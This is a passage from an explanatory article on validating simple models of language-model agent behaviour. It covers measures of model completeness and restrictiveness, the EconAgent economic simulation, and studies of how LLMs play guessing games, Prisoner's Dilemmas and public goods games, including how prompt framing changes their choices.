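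Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts the most common choice in each game. They split the data into ten parts, used nine to fill in the table and fit the model, and tested both on the tenth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test. Because they split up individual choices and used the same games throughout, the results measure how well the model predicts new choices in familiar games. Testing it on unfamiliar games would require holding back whole games.

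The lookup table needs many observations of each case. These are easy to collect when a language model answers the same short question a thousand times, but the same situation rarely comes up twice in a long conversation. For long conversations, a modeller can instead train a flexible machine-learning program on the same information and use its error as an estimate of the lowest error possible. The true minimum may be lower, so a toy model that matches the program could still have room to improve.

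"Best achievable" always means the best achievable with the information the predictor has. If a model is nearly complete and still makes many errors, a better formula that uses the same information won't help much. In version B above, the experimenter would need more information about the 60 runs with cooperation and the 40 without, such as whether the agents had received different instructions.

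### Repeated runs and rare changes

Language-model agents can behave differently in the same set-up because the language model picks its words partly at random. El and colleagues ran every group four times with the same characters, question and network, and the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome. For example, the original majority might survive in some runs but not in others. When the runs differ like this, a toy model that uses only the set-up can't predict all four correctly. An experimenter who runs each group only once can't tell whether a wrong prediction is due to a flaw in the toy model or to chance.

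El and colleagues responded by predicting the mix of outcomes across many groups. The predicted share of each outcome was off by about 3 percentage points on average for maths questions and 5 for political statements. This helps someone who wants to know how often a majority will be overturned. Predicting the mix is easier than predicting what a particular group will do, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. El and colleagues are clear that they have shown only that they can predict the mix.

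Plain accuracy can also mislead when agents rarely change their minds. If 10 agents in 100 switch sides in a round, a rule that predicts everyone will keep their current opinion is 90 per cent accurate, though it never predicts a change. So El and colleagues sorted the cases into four groups, by whether the agent switched or stayed and which side it ended up on, and averaged the accuracy across the groups. Predicting no change is right for every agent that stayed and wrong for every agent that switched, so it scores 50 per cent. Always predicting the more popular side also scores 50 per cent.

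The choice of measure can reverse a result. For agents based on Qwen3.5-9B that discussed unfamiliar political statements, copying the opening opinions was 74.8 per cent accurate over the eight rounds, while El and colleagues' main rule was 71.9 per cent accurate. On the balanced measure, the rule scored higher, at 69.2 against 65.1. Plain accuracy is reasonable if the aim is only to predict the agents' opinions, but the rule is supposed to explain why agents change their minds, so changes of opinion should count for more.

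In a further experiment, El and colleagues had agents reconsider at random moments instead of all at once, and returned to measuring plain accuracy. Their best rule also beat every baseline in this experiment, but on new maths questions and networks it scored 65.9 per cent against 65.0 for copying. Without the copying baseline, readers could not have seen how small the gain was.

### Restrictiveness

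A model can be nearly complete because it is so flexible that it would fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, check for this by fitting the model to made-up data. They set minimal conditions that any sensible data would meet, such as that nobody values a gamble at more than its top prize, and then generate random data sets that meet them. For each data set, they find the model's best fit and divide its error by the naive guess's error. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. The score is 0 if the model fits all the random data perfectly and 1 if it never improves on the naive guess.

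They tried this on cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles and allows for them misjudging probabilities, and on three models of the first choices people make in games. The game models had to predict what share of people would choose each option, which is harder than predicting the most popular one.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
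|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, probability parameters only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Level-1 with random errors | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with random errors | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory has the highest completeness, but it also achieved 71 per cent of the possible improvement on random data, so much of its success would have occurred whatever people had answered. The game models never got above 28 per cent on any random data set, so flexibility can't explain why the simple level-1 model reaches 73 per cent on real choices. Counting parameters is a poor substitute for testing on random data, because two models in the table scored 0.49 and 0.82 despite having two parameters each.

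The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of a theory that rules out little. When the chance of another round is above 50 per cent, the game has so many equilibria that a modeller who picks one after seeing the play can fit most of what agents might do. Predicting that cooperation will collapse when the chance falls to 10 per cent rules out much more, so it is a better test.

An older measure, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of possible data sets that a model can explain exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) illustrates a weakness of this measure with two models that each allow half of the possible patterns. They get the same score, even though only one captures a clear regularity. The newer measure has a weakness too, because its result depends on which random data researchers choose to generate. When Fudenberg,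 Gao and Liang varied the distribution of that data slightly, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and on gambles with three prizes it was 0.50. They concluded that the theory is flexible in all these cases, which seems right, but a small difference in restrictiveness shouldn't be used to choose between two models.

Both measures also give the model an advantage by using the parameters that best fit the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) removed this advantage by drawing the parameters from values that earlier studies had found plausible. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its fitted completeness. Expected utility, the standard theory in which people weigh each prize's value by its probability, kept 85 per cent, though it had much less to lose, since Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's version was only 18 per cent complete. Disappointment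 aversion, in which people dislike results that fall short of their expectations, kept 3 per cent, so nearly all its apparent success came from the fitting.

Einsiedler also found that the formulas alone allow most behaviour, but that restricting the parameters to plausible values rules out most of it. So a flexible toy model can still make a precise prediction if its user knows the parameters beforehand. Economists have decades of estimates for people, but modellers of AI agents usually have to measure the parameters themselves, because comparable estimates are rare and an estimate for one language model may be wrong for the next.

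### Results that need no behaviour

Some tests are impossible to fail. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which each household is a language-model agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. *EconAgent* (2023), the paper that introduced it, cited two economic regularities as signs that the simulation was realistic. The Phillips curve is the tendency of wages to rise more slowly when unemployment is high, and Okun's law is the tendency of unemployment to rise when output grows slowly or shrinks. The simulation showed both, with correlations of −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When households followed fixed rules instead, the Phillips curve was reversed, so the language model seemed to make the simulation more realistic.

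Itkin rebuilt this economy and had the households flip a coin each month to decide whether to work. Okun's law became even stronger, with a correlation of −0.998, because output in EconAgent depends almost entirely on how many households work. If 90 households in 100 work one year and 80 the next, unemployment doubles and output falls by about a ninth, regardless of why the households made their choices. Since households that choose at random also produce Okun's law, it can't be evidence that language-model households behave like real ones.

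The same thing could happen in much simpler models. In the public goods game described earlier, every token an agent contributes leaves the group one token richer. If an experimenter found that generous groups of language models earn more, that result would follow from the rules of the game alone.

The Phillips curve is a better test. Wages in EconAgent respond to shortages and gluts of goods, with no direct link from employment to wages, so the curve depends on how the households behave. Itkin traced it to their willingness to work more when prices are rising. To check this, Itkin took an artificial policy with that habit, fitted a twelve-parameter surrogate to its individual decisions, and ran the surrogate in the market. The correlation was −0.569 ± 0.138, compared with a published figure of −0.619 that the fitting did not use. A policy without the habit produced almost no curve. The correlation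 also strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, so figures are comparable only between economies of the same size.

This shows that the habit is enough to produce the curve, but not that the language-model households had it. Before using a pattern as a test, Itkin advises running the simulation with agents that have no relevant behaviour and discarding the pattern if it still appears. This general advice is still sound and takes almost no effort to follow.

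### Matching several patterns

Even a pattern that depends on behaviour may have more than one cause. Itkin compared three possible causes of the Phillips curve. Work that responds to prices could lower the correlation to −0.80, a change in spending habits could lower it only to about −0.43, and work that responds to employment gave a positive correlation. Only the first can produce the published correlation of −0.619. If the published figure had been −0.40, either of the first two could have produced it. A second pattern would then help distinguish them, such as whether households spend a larger or smaller share of their money when unemployment is high.

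Ecologists have turned this idea into a method called pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues described in *Science* in 2005. The modeller compares a simulation with several observed patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as the behaviour of single animals and the size of the population. Each pattern may be easy to reproduce alone, but few models will reproduce them all.

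The equation that El and colleagues fitted came close to the right mix of group outcomes, but it predicted too many individual agents that switch sides repeatedly. A test of group outcomes alone would have missed this error. The equation may still be good enough for forecasting majorities, but it is less reliable for describing what any one agent is doing.

Economists who simulate whole economies often check their models against a list of known regularities. *A basic macroeconomic agent-based model for analyzing monetary regime shifts* (2022) compares its conventional simulation with a numbered list in which the Phillips curve is number eleven and Okun's law number twelve. Such a list is much harder to match than a single pattern, as long as the entries are independent and none is true by arithmetic. For EconAgent, including Okun's law would make the list longer but no harder to match.

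Agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate many individuals and watch what happens to the group, is much older than language models, and its practitioners have long argued about how to validate it. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews social simulations built from language models, and the answer to its title question seems to be no. The journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* published the review in 2026 under a new title, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

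Validation is difficult here partly because simulated households that write fluently about jobs and prices can seem realistic however the economy around them behaves. The *EconAgent* paper called its results numerically plausible and noted that unemployment generally stayed between 2 and 12 per cent, in line with real economies. But many wrong models would also keep unemployment in that range.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks on whether results survive changes to the set-up. Itkin ran a small check of this kind by having a different language model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, make the households' decisions. Itkin varied whether the model reasoned before it answered and whether the prompt described inflation in plain or stronger words, then fitted a surrogate to the answers in each case. With reasoning, the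 Phillips correlation was −0.73 with plain words and −0.66 with stronger ones. Without reasoning, it was −0.43 with plain words and +0.04, or almost no correlation, with stronger ones. Related models that reasoned gave −0.78 and −0.84, and no set-up reliably reproduced the published figure. The curve is therefore fairly stable when the model reasons first, but its exact strength depends on the model and the prompt.

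## Do language models play simple games as theory predicts?

Language models play some games much as theory predicts and others quite differently, and two models often make different choices in the same game. Most researchers compare a model's choices with the Nash equilibrium. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a study of 22 models, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) objected that this comparison ignores how many steps ahead a player reasons. Two other economic theories, both developed to describe people, allow for players who stop reasoning early or make mistakes.

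### Three predictions

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody should guess higher than that. But if nobody does, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating this reasoning pushes the limit toward 0, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

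In level-*k* reasoning, players stop this kind of argument after a fixed number of steps. Level-0 players guess at random and average 50, so a level-1 player guesses two thirds of that, or 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2, a level-3 player guesses 14.8, and a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 as *k* grows. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, people guessed about 37 on average. That makes the target about 24.5, so a level-2 player would do much better than one who guessed 0.

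In a quantal response model, players can make any mistake but are less likely to make mistakes that reduce their expected payoff more. In the model's usual form, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(*λu*), where *u* is the action's expected payoff and *λ* measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and at a very high *λ* it almost always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

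In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting earns 1 + *q* more than cooperating if the partner cooperates with probability *q*. If both players are equally prone to mistakes and know it, each cooperates with probability

*q* = 1/(1 + e^(*λ*(1 + *q*))).

This gives 23 per cent cooperation when *λ* is 1 and 4 per cent when *λ* is 3. It never gives more than 50 per cent, because defecting is always the better choice. So if a model cooperates most of the time in a single round, or in the last round of a repeated game, random mistakes can't explain it.

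The theories also make different predictions about stakes. If every payoff is tripled, the Nash equilibrium stays the same, but quantal response predicts fewer mistakes. *More at Stake* (2026) found that changing the stakes in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma changed how much five language models cooperated. But quantal response doesn't explain why all five models cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one when no payoff was above 1.

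### How many steps do models reason?

Studies of the guessing game have found very different depths of reasoning in language models. Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* placed language-model agents between level 0 and level 1, lower than people. In a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues, leading models guessed around 18, which is between levels 2 and 3.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether a model's size determines its depth of reasoning. To limit other differences between models, Teo used a single family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo combined these with five temperatures (the setting for randomness), two levels of compression, versions with and without training to follow instructions, and three wordings of the task, for a total of 360 combinations, or cells.

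If size adds depth of reasoning, larger models should guess lower. They did at three of the five temperatures, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes. This is weak evidence, because four sizes would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. One of the excluded models, the 3-billion model, guessed about 0.9 under heavy compression, which looks like equilibrium play, but about 44.5 under lighter compression. Teo attributes the low guess to the compression. The other excluded model, the largest, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. No level-k player starting from 50 would choose that number, but it is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps of the equilibrium argument and stopped.

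Teo also found that identical agents do not reproduce the variety among people. Human guesses cluster at several levels, while each model's guesses cluster at one or two points. Raising the temperature spreads the guesses around the same point, much as quantal response would, but does not create players who reason to different depths. Mixing differently configured agents came closer to human variety. On Teo's measure of spread, a single configuration scored 0.109, a mixture 0.179 and people 0.200. A modeller who wants agents to stand in for a human population therefore has to vary how the agents are configured.

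### Agents that don't adjust

Teo's other game was a public goods game for groups of four. Each agent received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the Nash equilibrium is to contribute nothing. The 96 people in the comparison group reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round on average. Contributions from models of every size rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of reasoning when they recognise the type of game and keep to it whatever happens.

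The flat contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When Teo told the largest model what the others were contributing on average, it gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, which is close to what many people do. Suppose each agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the others' average. Four such agents that start at 10 tokens will stay at 10 forever, although each is responding to the others. If they instead give 2 tokens plus 0.6 of the average, their contributions will drift down towards 5. To find out whether an agent adjusts, an experimenter has to change what its partners do.

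Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested language models against scripted partners in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They first had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, play 1,224 ten-round games against one another, covering every basic type of two-player, two-option game. They divided each model's score by the most it could have earned if its partner had always made the choice that was best for it. GPT-4 got 87 per cent in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 80 per cent in games where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one.

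The Battle of the Sexes is one such matching game. One player gets 10 and the other 7 if both choose football, the reverse if both choose ballet, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. People often settle this by taking turns. But when GPT-4 played as the one who earns more from football, against a scripted partner that alternated, it chose football every time. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, whereas taking turns would have earned each player 85.

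A level-1 player that never learned would behave this way, since against a partner who picks at random, football earns 5 on average and ballet 3.5. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next move, it got the alternation right from round five. But it began to take turns only when they had it make this prediction before each choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating, but after a single defection by its partner it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that players sometimes make mistakes. They also had 195 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes against GPT-4. The version that predicted the other player's move before choosing its own coordinated better with people in the Battle of the Sexes and raised their scores,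 but scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly changed.

### What happens in the last round?

When players know how many rounds a Prisoner's Dilemma will last, theory predicts defection in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round. Later studies of newer models seem to have conflicting results.

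*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The prompts gave the number of rounds and the full history, and labelled the options with neutral letters. In coordination games, the models' scores were fairly close. In ten games about cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated at the start and end of ten-round games.

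| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models followed only the first step of backward induction. They defected in round ten, when nobody could punish a defection, but not in round nine. GPT-5 Nano defected in every round, as full backward induction predicts. However, it may defect whatever the game, and testing this would require games without a known ending.

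Claude Opus 4.6 showed no visible change in behaviour in the last round. Over the whole game, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner defected. Its 57 per cent cooperation rate in the last round therefore probably reflects how many of its partners had just defected, rather than random choice. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

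Teo ran a separate, smaller test of Qwen 2.5 and found no defection in the last round. The largest model did respond to the kind of game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the ending was uncertain than when the length was fixed. But even when Teo made clear that it was the last round, the model contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. Teo treats the fifth result as noise.

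In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) got both results in one experiment. They told five models that a Prisoner's Dilemma would last exactly ten rounds, and paired each model with itself and with the other four. GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of every game, then defected. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round. Quantal response can't explain why these four always cooperated in the last round, since it allows at most 50 per cent cooperation there.

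Teo and Affonso conflict partly because Teo describes Affonso's models as collapsing into defection at the end. Some did, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Teo suggests that the rest of the conflict arose because Qwen 2.5 was too small to manage backward induction. That may be true, but size can't be the whole explanation, because several much stronger models also cooperated to the end.

Training also seems to matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro always cooperated in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games, while Gemini 3 Pro never did in Affonso's, although these experiments also differed in other ways. The game may also matter. Teo's agents chose an amount between 0 and 20 tokens in a group of four, whereas many of Affonso's games offered two players two options. Room to reason in writing might help models play as theory predicts. Akata and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a one-token answer, about one word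 or less, while Affonso allowed models at least 4,096 tokens. But Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated with that much room. An experimenter could separate these causes by running Qwen 2.5 in Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma and Gemini 3 Pro in Teo's public goods game, each with and without room to reason.

Affonso's figures for the leading models also need some care, because those models played only against scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and partner. The trial counts for the two halves of the study also add up to more than the stated total. Chance can't explain the difference between 54 per cent and 0 for Gemini 3 Pro, but it may explain smaller differences.

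A model's cooperation rate also depends on its partners. Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6, at 71.5 per cent, with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, at 39.8 per cent, and suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But Haiku's partners were mostly other models, and they had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Opus's scripted partners. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to cooperation and defection as it did in the experiment, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, closing about a third of the gap. This estimate is rough because partners also respond to how a model treats them.

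### Habit or fear of retaliation?

Pal and colleagues also lowered the chance of another round from 99 per cent to 50 per cent, which helps to show whether models cooperate from habit or from fear of retaliation. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change their strategies, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance fell, which is what theory predicts. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium at 50 per cent, so a test at 10 per cent would be more decisive.

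Claude Sonnet 4's strategy is not an equilibrium at any of these values. It defects after its partner has exploited it and cooperates in every other case, including after both have defected. A partner that always defects therefore earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, starting with 5. This averages 3 a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the larger payoff comes first. If the game continues with probability *p* after each round, the defector's expected total is (5 + *p*)/(1 − *p*²), compared with 3/(1 − *p*) from cooperating. The first is larger whenever *p* is below 1, so the partner does better by defecting. Even so, this strategy came first in 12 of 15 tournaments between the five models' strategies, because the others were mostly willing to cooperate.

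### Comparisons with people

If stronger reasoning moves models towards equilibrium, reasoning models should contribute less to public goods. Teo cites two studies from 2025, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that models trained to reason at length free-ride more. Affonso's results are less clear. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about equally often with extended reasoning (39.3 per cent) and without it (39.8), and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5 and 28.5). DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more often (36.6 per cent) than its ordinary model V3 (31.0). Only three of the ten games behind these figures are public goods games, so an effect limited to public goods could be hard to see.

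*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compares three small models with people and with equilibrium predictions. It uses an earlier experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single-round games. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 and mutual defection 5. The payoff for a lone defector varied from 5 to 15 and for a lone cooperator from 0 to 10, which gives 121 games. These include Prisoner's Dilemmas, stag hunts, and games in which cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does.

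People cooperated 48 per cent of the time, and most followed rules simpler than equilibrium reasoning. The largest group, 30 per cent, cooperated only when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as a lone defector, which suggests that they didn't want to earn less than others. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the human pattern, with 40 per cent cooperation. Qwen 2.5 7B was close to the Nash equilibrium, but models from the same family were far from it in Teo's public goods game. A model that follows the equilibrium in one game may therefore not follow it in another.

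The results depended heavily on how the researchers collected the answers. When they asked Llama for just the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only with their fourth method, in which Llama reasoned through prompted steps and Qwen threw out answers with faulty logic. Because the human results were already available, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have registered predictions for games that people have not yet played, which will be a fairer test. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the wording of a prompt also matters, including the language it is written in.

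### Fifty agents and a network effect

With many players, an agent has to predict what a whole group will do. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its game with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. Attending is worth 1 to the first scholar, 2 to the second and so on up to 6, plus 0.5 for each other person who comes, and it costs 4.4. The sixth scholar will go even if nobody else does, since 6 is more than 4.4. Knowing this, the fifth expects 5.5 and goes too. The fourth expects 5 and the third expects 4.5, so they also go. The second expects only 4 and stays at home. In equilibrium, everyone correctly predicts that four scholars will attend.

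Liu and colleagues gave a larger version of the game to 50 agents based on GPT-5, with values from 0 to 49 and either a weak or a strong benefit from others' attendance. They asked each agent to predict the turnout at prices for which the equilibrium was 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 participants. The agents' predictions differed from one another, and were too low when the price was low and too high when it was high. Showing the agents earlier rounds helped if prices had moved steadily in one direction, but not if they had moved back and forth.

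Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that equilibrium reasoning does not arise in such agents. But the direction of the error proves little when all 50 agents should take part or when none should, because a wrong prediction can only be too low in the first case and too high in the second. Agents that guessed at random would err in the same directions.

Level-k reasoning also predicts these errors. Suppose each other participant adds 0.75 to the value of joining and the price is 36.75, just low enough for everyone to join in equilibrium. An agent that expects 25 others to join will do so if its own value is at least 18, and 32 agents meet that condition. An agent that reasons one step further expects those 32 to join, and 37 agents would join on that expectation. An agent that stops after a few steps therefore predicts too low a turnout, and at high prices the same reasoning gives too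 high a prediction. To tell shallow reasoning from noise, a researcher could check whether the predictions cluster at steps such as 32 and 37 or scatter around the middle.

### Playing against a likely copy

A language-model agent may play against a copy of itself, which complicates the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is better if the other player's choice is held fixed, but a copy will probably choose whatever the agent chooses. If an agent believes that its partner will match its choice with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 3*r* on average and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is at least as good when *r* is 5/7 (about 71 per cent) or more. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should take into account a correlation that its choice doesn't cause, so this calculation does not refute the standard analysis.

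If models cooperate more with copies of themselves, they might be favouring their own kind, or they might expect a copy to choose as they do. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, ICML 2026) separated the two explanations in a study of over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Cooperation depended on the correlation the models expected between their own choices and the other player's. They cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy.

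*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) supports this with evidence from models' written reasoning. The researchers told models how similar their partner was and had another language model sort the reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. The models mostly tried to maximise their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. As similarity rose, they argued more often, in up to 96 per cent of cases, that similar players will choose alike and should therefore cooperate. Written reasoning doesn't always show why a model made a choice, but here it agrees with the behaviour that Cuhel and colleagues observed.

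Models turned similarity into a prediction of the partner's choice in different ways. Some treated a similarity of 50 per cent as a 50 per cent chance that the partner would match their choice. Most of these assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. If the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector, cooperating is then worth 1.5 and defecting 1, so the agent should cooperate. A few assumed that the partner would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did, which makes defecting worth 3 and cooperating still only 1.5. The first assumption favours cooperation at any similarity above one third, and the second only above 71 per cent. Between those thresholds, two models could reason correctly from the same payoffs and similarity score and make opposite choices.

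A toy model with a correlation term makes testable predictions. For example, if the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 9, the 71 per cent threshold rises to 82 per cent. Agents that cooperate because they expect correlation should need to expect a stronger correlation before they cooperate, while agents that favour their own kind have no reason to respond in this way.

Cuhel and colleagues also found large differences between model families in how they forgive or exploit partners in repeated games. The same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects in different families. Perhaps some models interpret "rational" as defecting whatever the partner does, and others as cooperating on the assumption that similar players will reason alike. A modeller therefore can't assume that the instruction will make an agent behave like the rational player of game theory.

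### Forecasting choices from a small sample

Because models differ so much, a practical alternative to a general theory is to measure each model and predict its behaviour from the measurements. Cuhel and colleagues measured each model in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, then predicted its behaviour in held-out scenarios. The predictions had an average *R*² of 0.51 and a maximum of 0.70.

*R*² compares the squared errors of the forecasts with those of a guesser who always predicts the average:

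*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts)/(squared error of always guessing the average).

An *R*² of 0.51 leaves 49 per cent of the variation unexplained. Typical error depends on the square root of that share, so the forecasts' error is still 70 per cent as large as the error from always guessing the average. If a model's cooperation rate typically varies by 30 percentage points around its average, the forecasts will typically miss by 21 points, or by about 16 at the best *R*² of 0.70. That is accurate enough to tell a mostly cooperative scenario from a mostly hostile one, but not to guarantee that an agent will cooperate in at least 80 per cent of cases.

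Some of the unexplained variation may be impossible to predict. If randomness in the models' answers accounted for a fifth of the total variation, no method could exceed an *R*² of 0.80, and the average forecast would already be 64 per cent complete in the sense of Fudenberg and colleagues. Repeating each scenario many times would show how much forecasts could still improve. An average *R*² also doesn't show which scenarios a method gets wrong. A method could score well because it predicts ordinary scenarios accurately, yet be badly wrong about the few in which an agent would do serious harm, which matter most to a safety assessor.

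Holding back scenarios tests whether forecasts for a familiar model carry over to new situations, but not whether measurements on some models help forecast an unfamiliar one. Anyone who buys or regulates AI agents will usually need both tests, since the agent and the situation may both be new.

A short calibration is also useful because models change quickly. The newest models in Affonso's study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released successors. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. On these figures, a company that upgrades its agents would be unwise to rely on its old results, and it can repeat ten scenarios in an afternoon.

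## Is the observed behaviour caused by the interaction or by something else?

A group of language-model agents can behave as a toy model of interaction predicts even if the interaction had little effect on their behaviour. If ten agents discuss whether the Earth is flat and all conclude that it isn't, a model of persuasion fits the result, but they would probably have said so without the discussion. The main alternative explanations are the wording of the prompt, the language model's memorisation of published games, cues that reveal a test, and the opinions the agents would have expressed before they interacted. An experimenter can check each explanation by changing one part of the set-up and keeping the rest the same.

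### The wording of the prompt

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) found early on that framing, meaning the wording and story around a choice, affects how language models play games even when the payoffs stay the same. In game theory, framing should make no difference. The study had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four single-round games, each set in five stories, such as a meeting between two chief executives or a chat between two friends. Each model played every combination 300 times. GPT-4 always cooperated in the story about friends, whatever the game. In the other stories it mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt. GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the game, and it often defected even in a game where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

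These stories may have changed the model's goal as well as the wording. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it wrote in the friends story that the ultimate goal was to benefit the friendship, and in the business story that both firms wanted to maximise profit. An agent that cares about its friend's payoff is playing a different game from the one in the table. So the result shows that the printed payoffs don't determine which game a model is playing, but it doesn't show that the model plays badly. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) later estimated that the friends story produced 31 percentage points more cooperation than the business story, but it used rates reconstructed from published work instead of new runs, so it adds little independent evidence.

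In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments with four more recent models. The models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The researchers varied whether the prompt described the game neutrally, in moral terms or in terms of risk. They also varied whether the agent's persona, a description of its character and strategy, was in plain, descriptive or tabular form, though its content was meant to stay the same. They ran each version 30 times. The table shows the largest change in cooperation when two copies of a model played each other.

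| Model | Change from the game's wording | Change from the persona's format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.3 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 (could be chance) | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time under the plain persona and 23 per cent under the descriptive one. An experimenter who tried only one would have reported either that GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperates with itself or that it seldom does. The researchers intended the two versions to be equivalent, but a fuller description can carry extra meaning, so the difference may not be purely an effect of format.

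Ye and colleagues also made the same change with four scripted partners: one always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one played tit-for-tat. Against these partners, GPT-5.2's cooperation changed by only 27 points on average. Playing against another language model instead of a script also made the effect larger for Claude (by 46 points) and Gemini (by 29 points), but made it 9 points smaller for DeepSeek.

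Retaliation can produce this kind of amplification. Suppose agents defect for ever once their partner has defected, and a new persona raises the chance of an unprovoked defection from 1 to 10 per cent a round. Against a partner that always cooperates, the agent's cooperation falls from 99 to 90 per cent. If two such agents play each other for ten rounds, it falls from about 91 to about 45 per cent, because one defection by either agent ends cooperation for both. The persona's wording and the interaction both cause this fall, and a toy model of retaliation could describe the interaction correctly but miss the effect of the wording.

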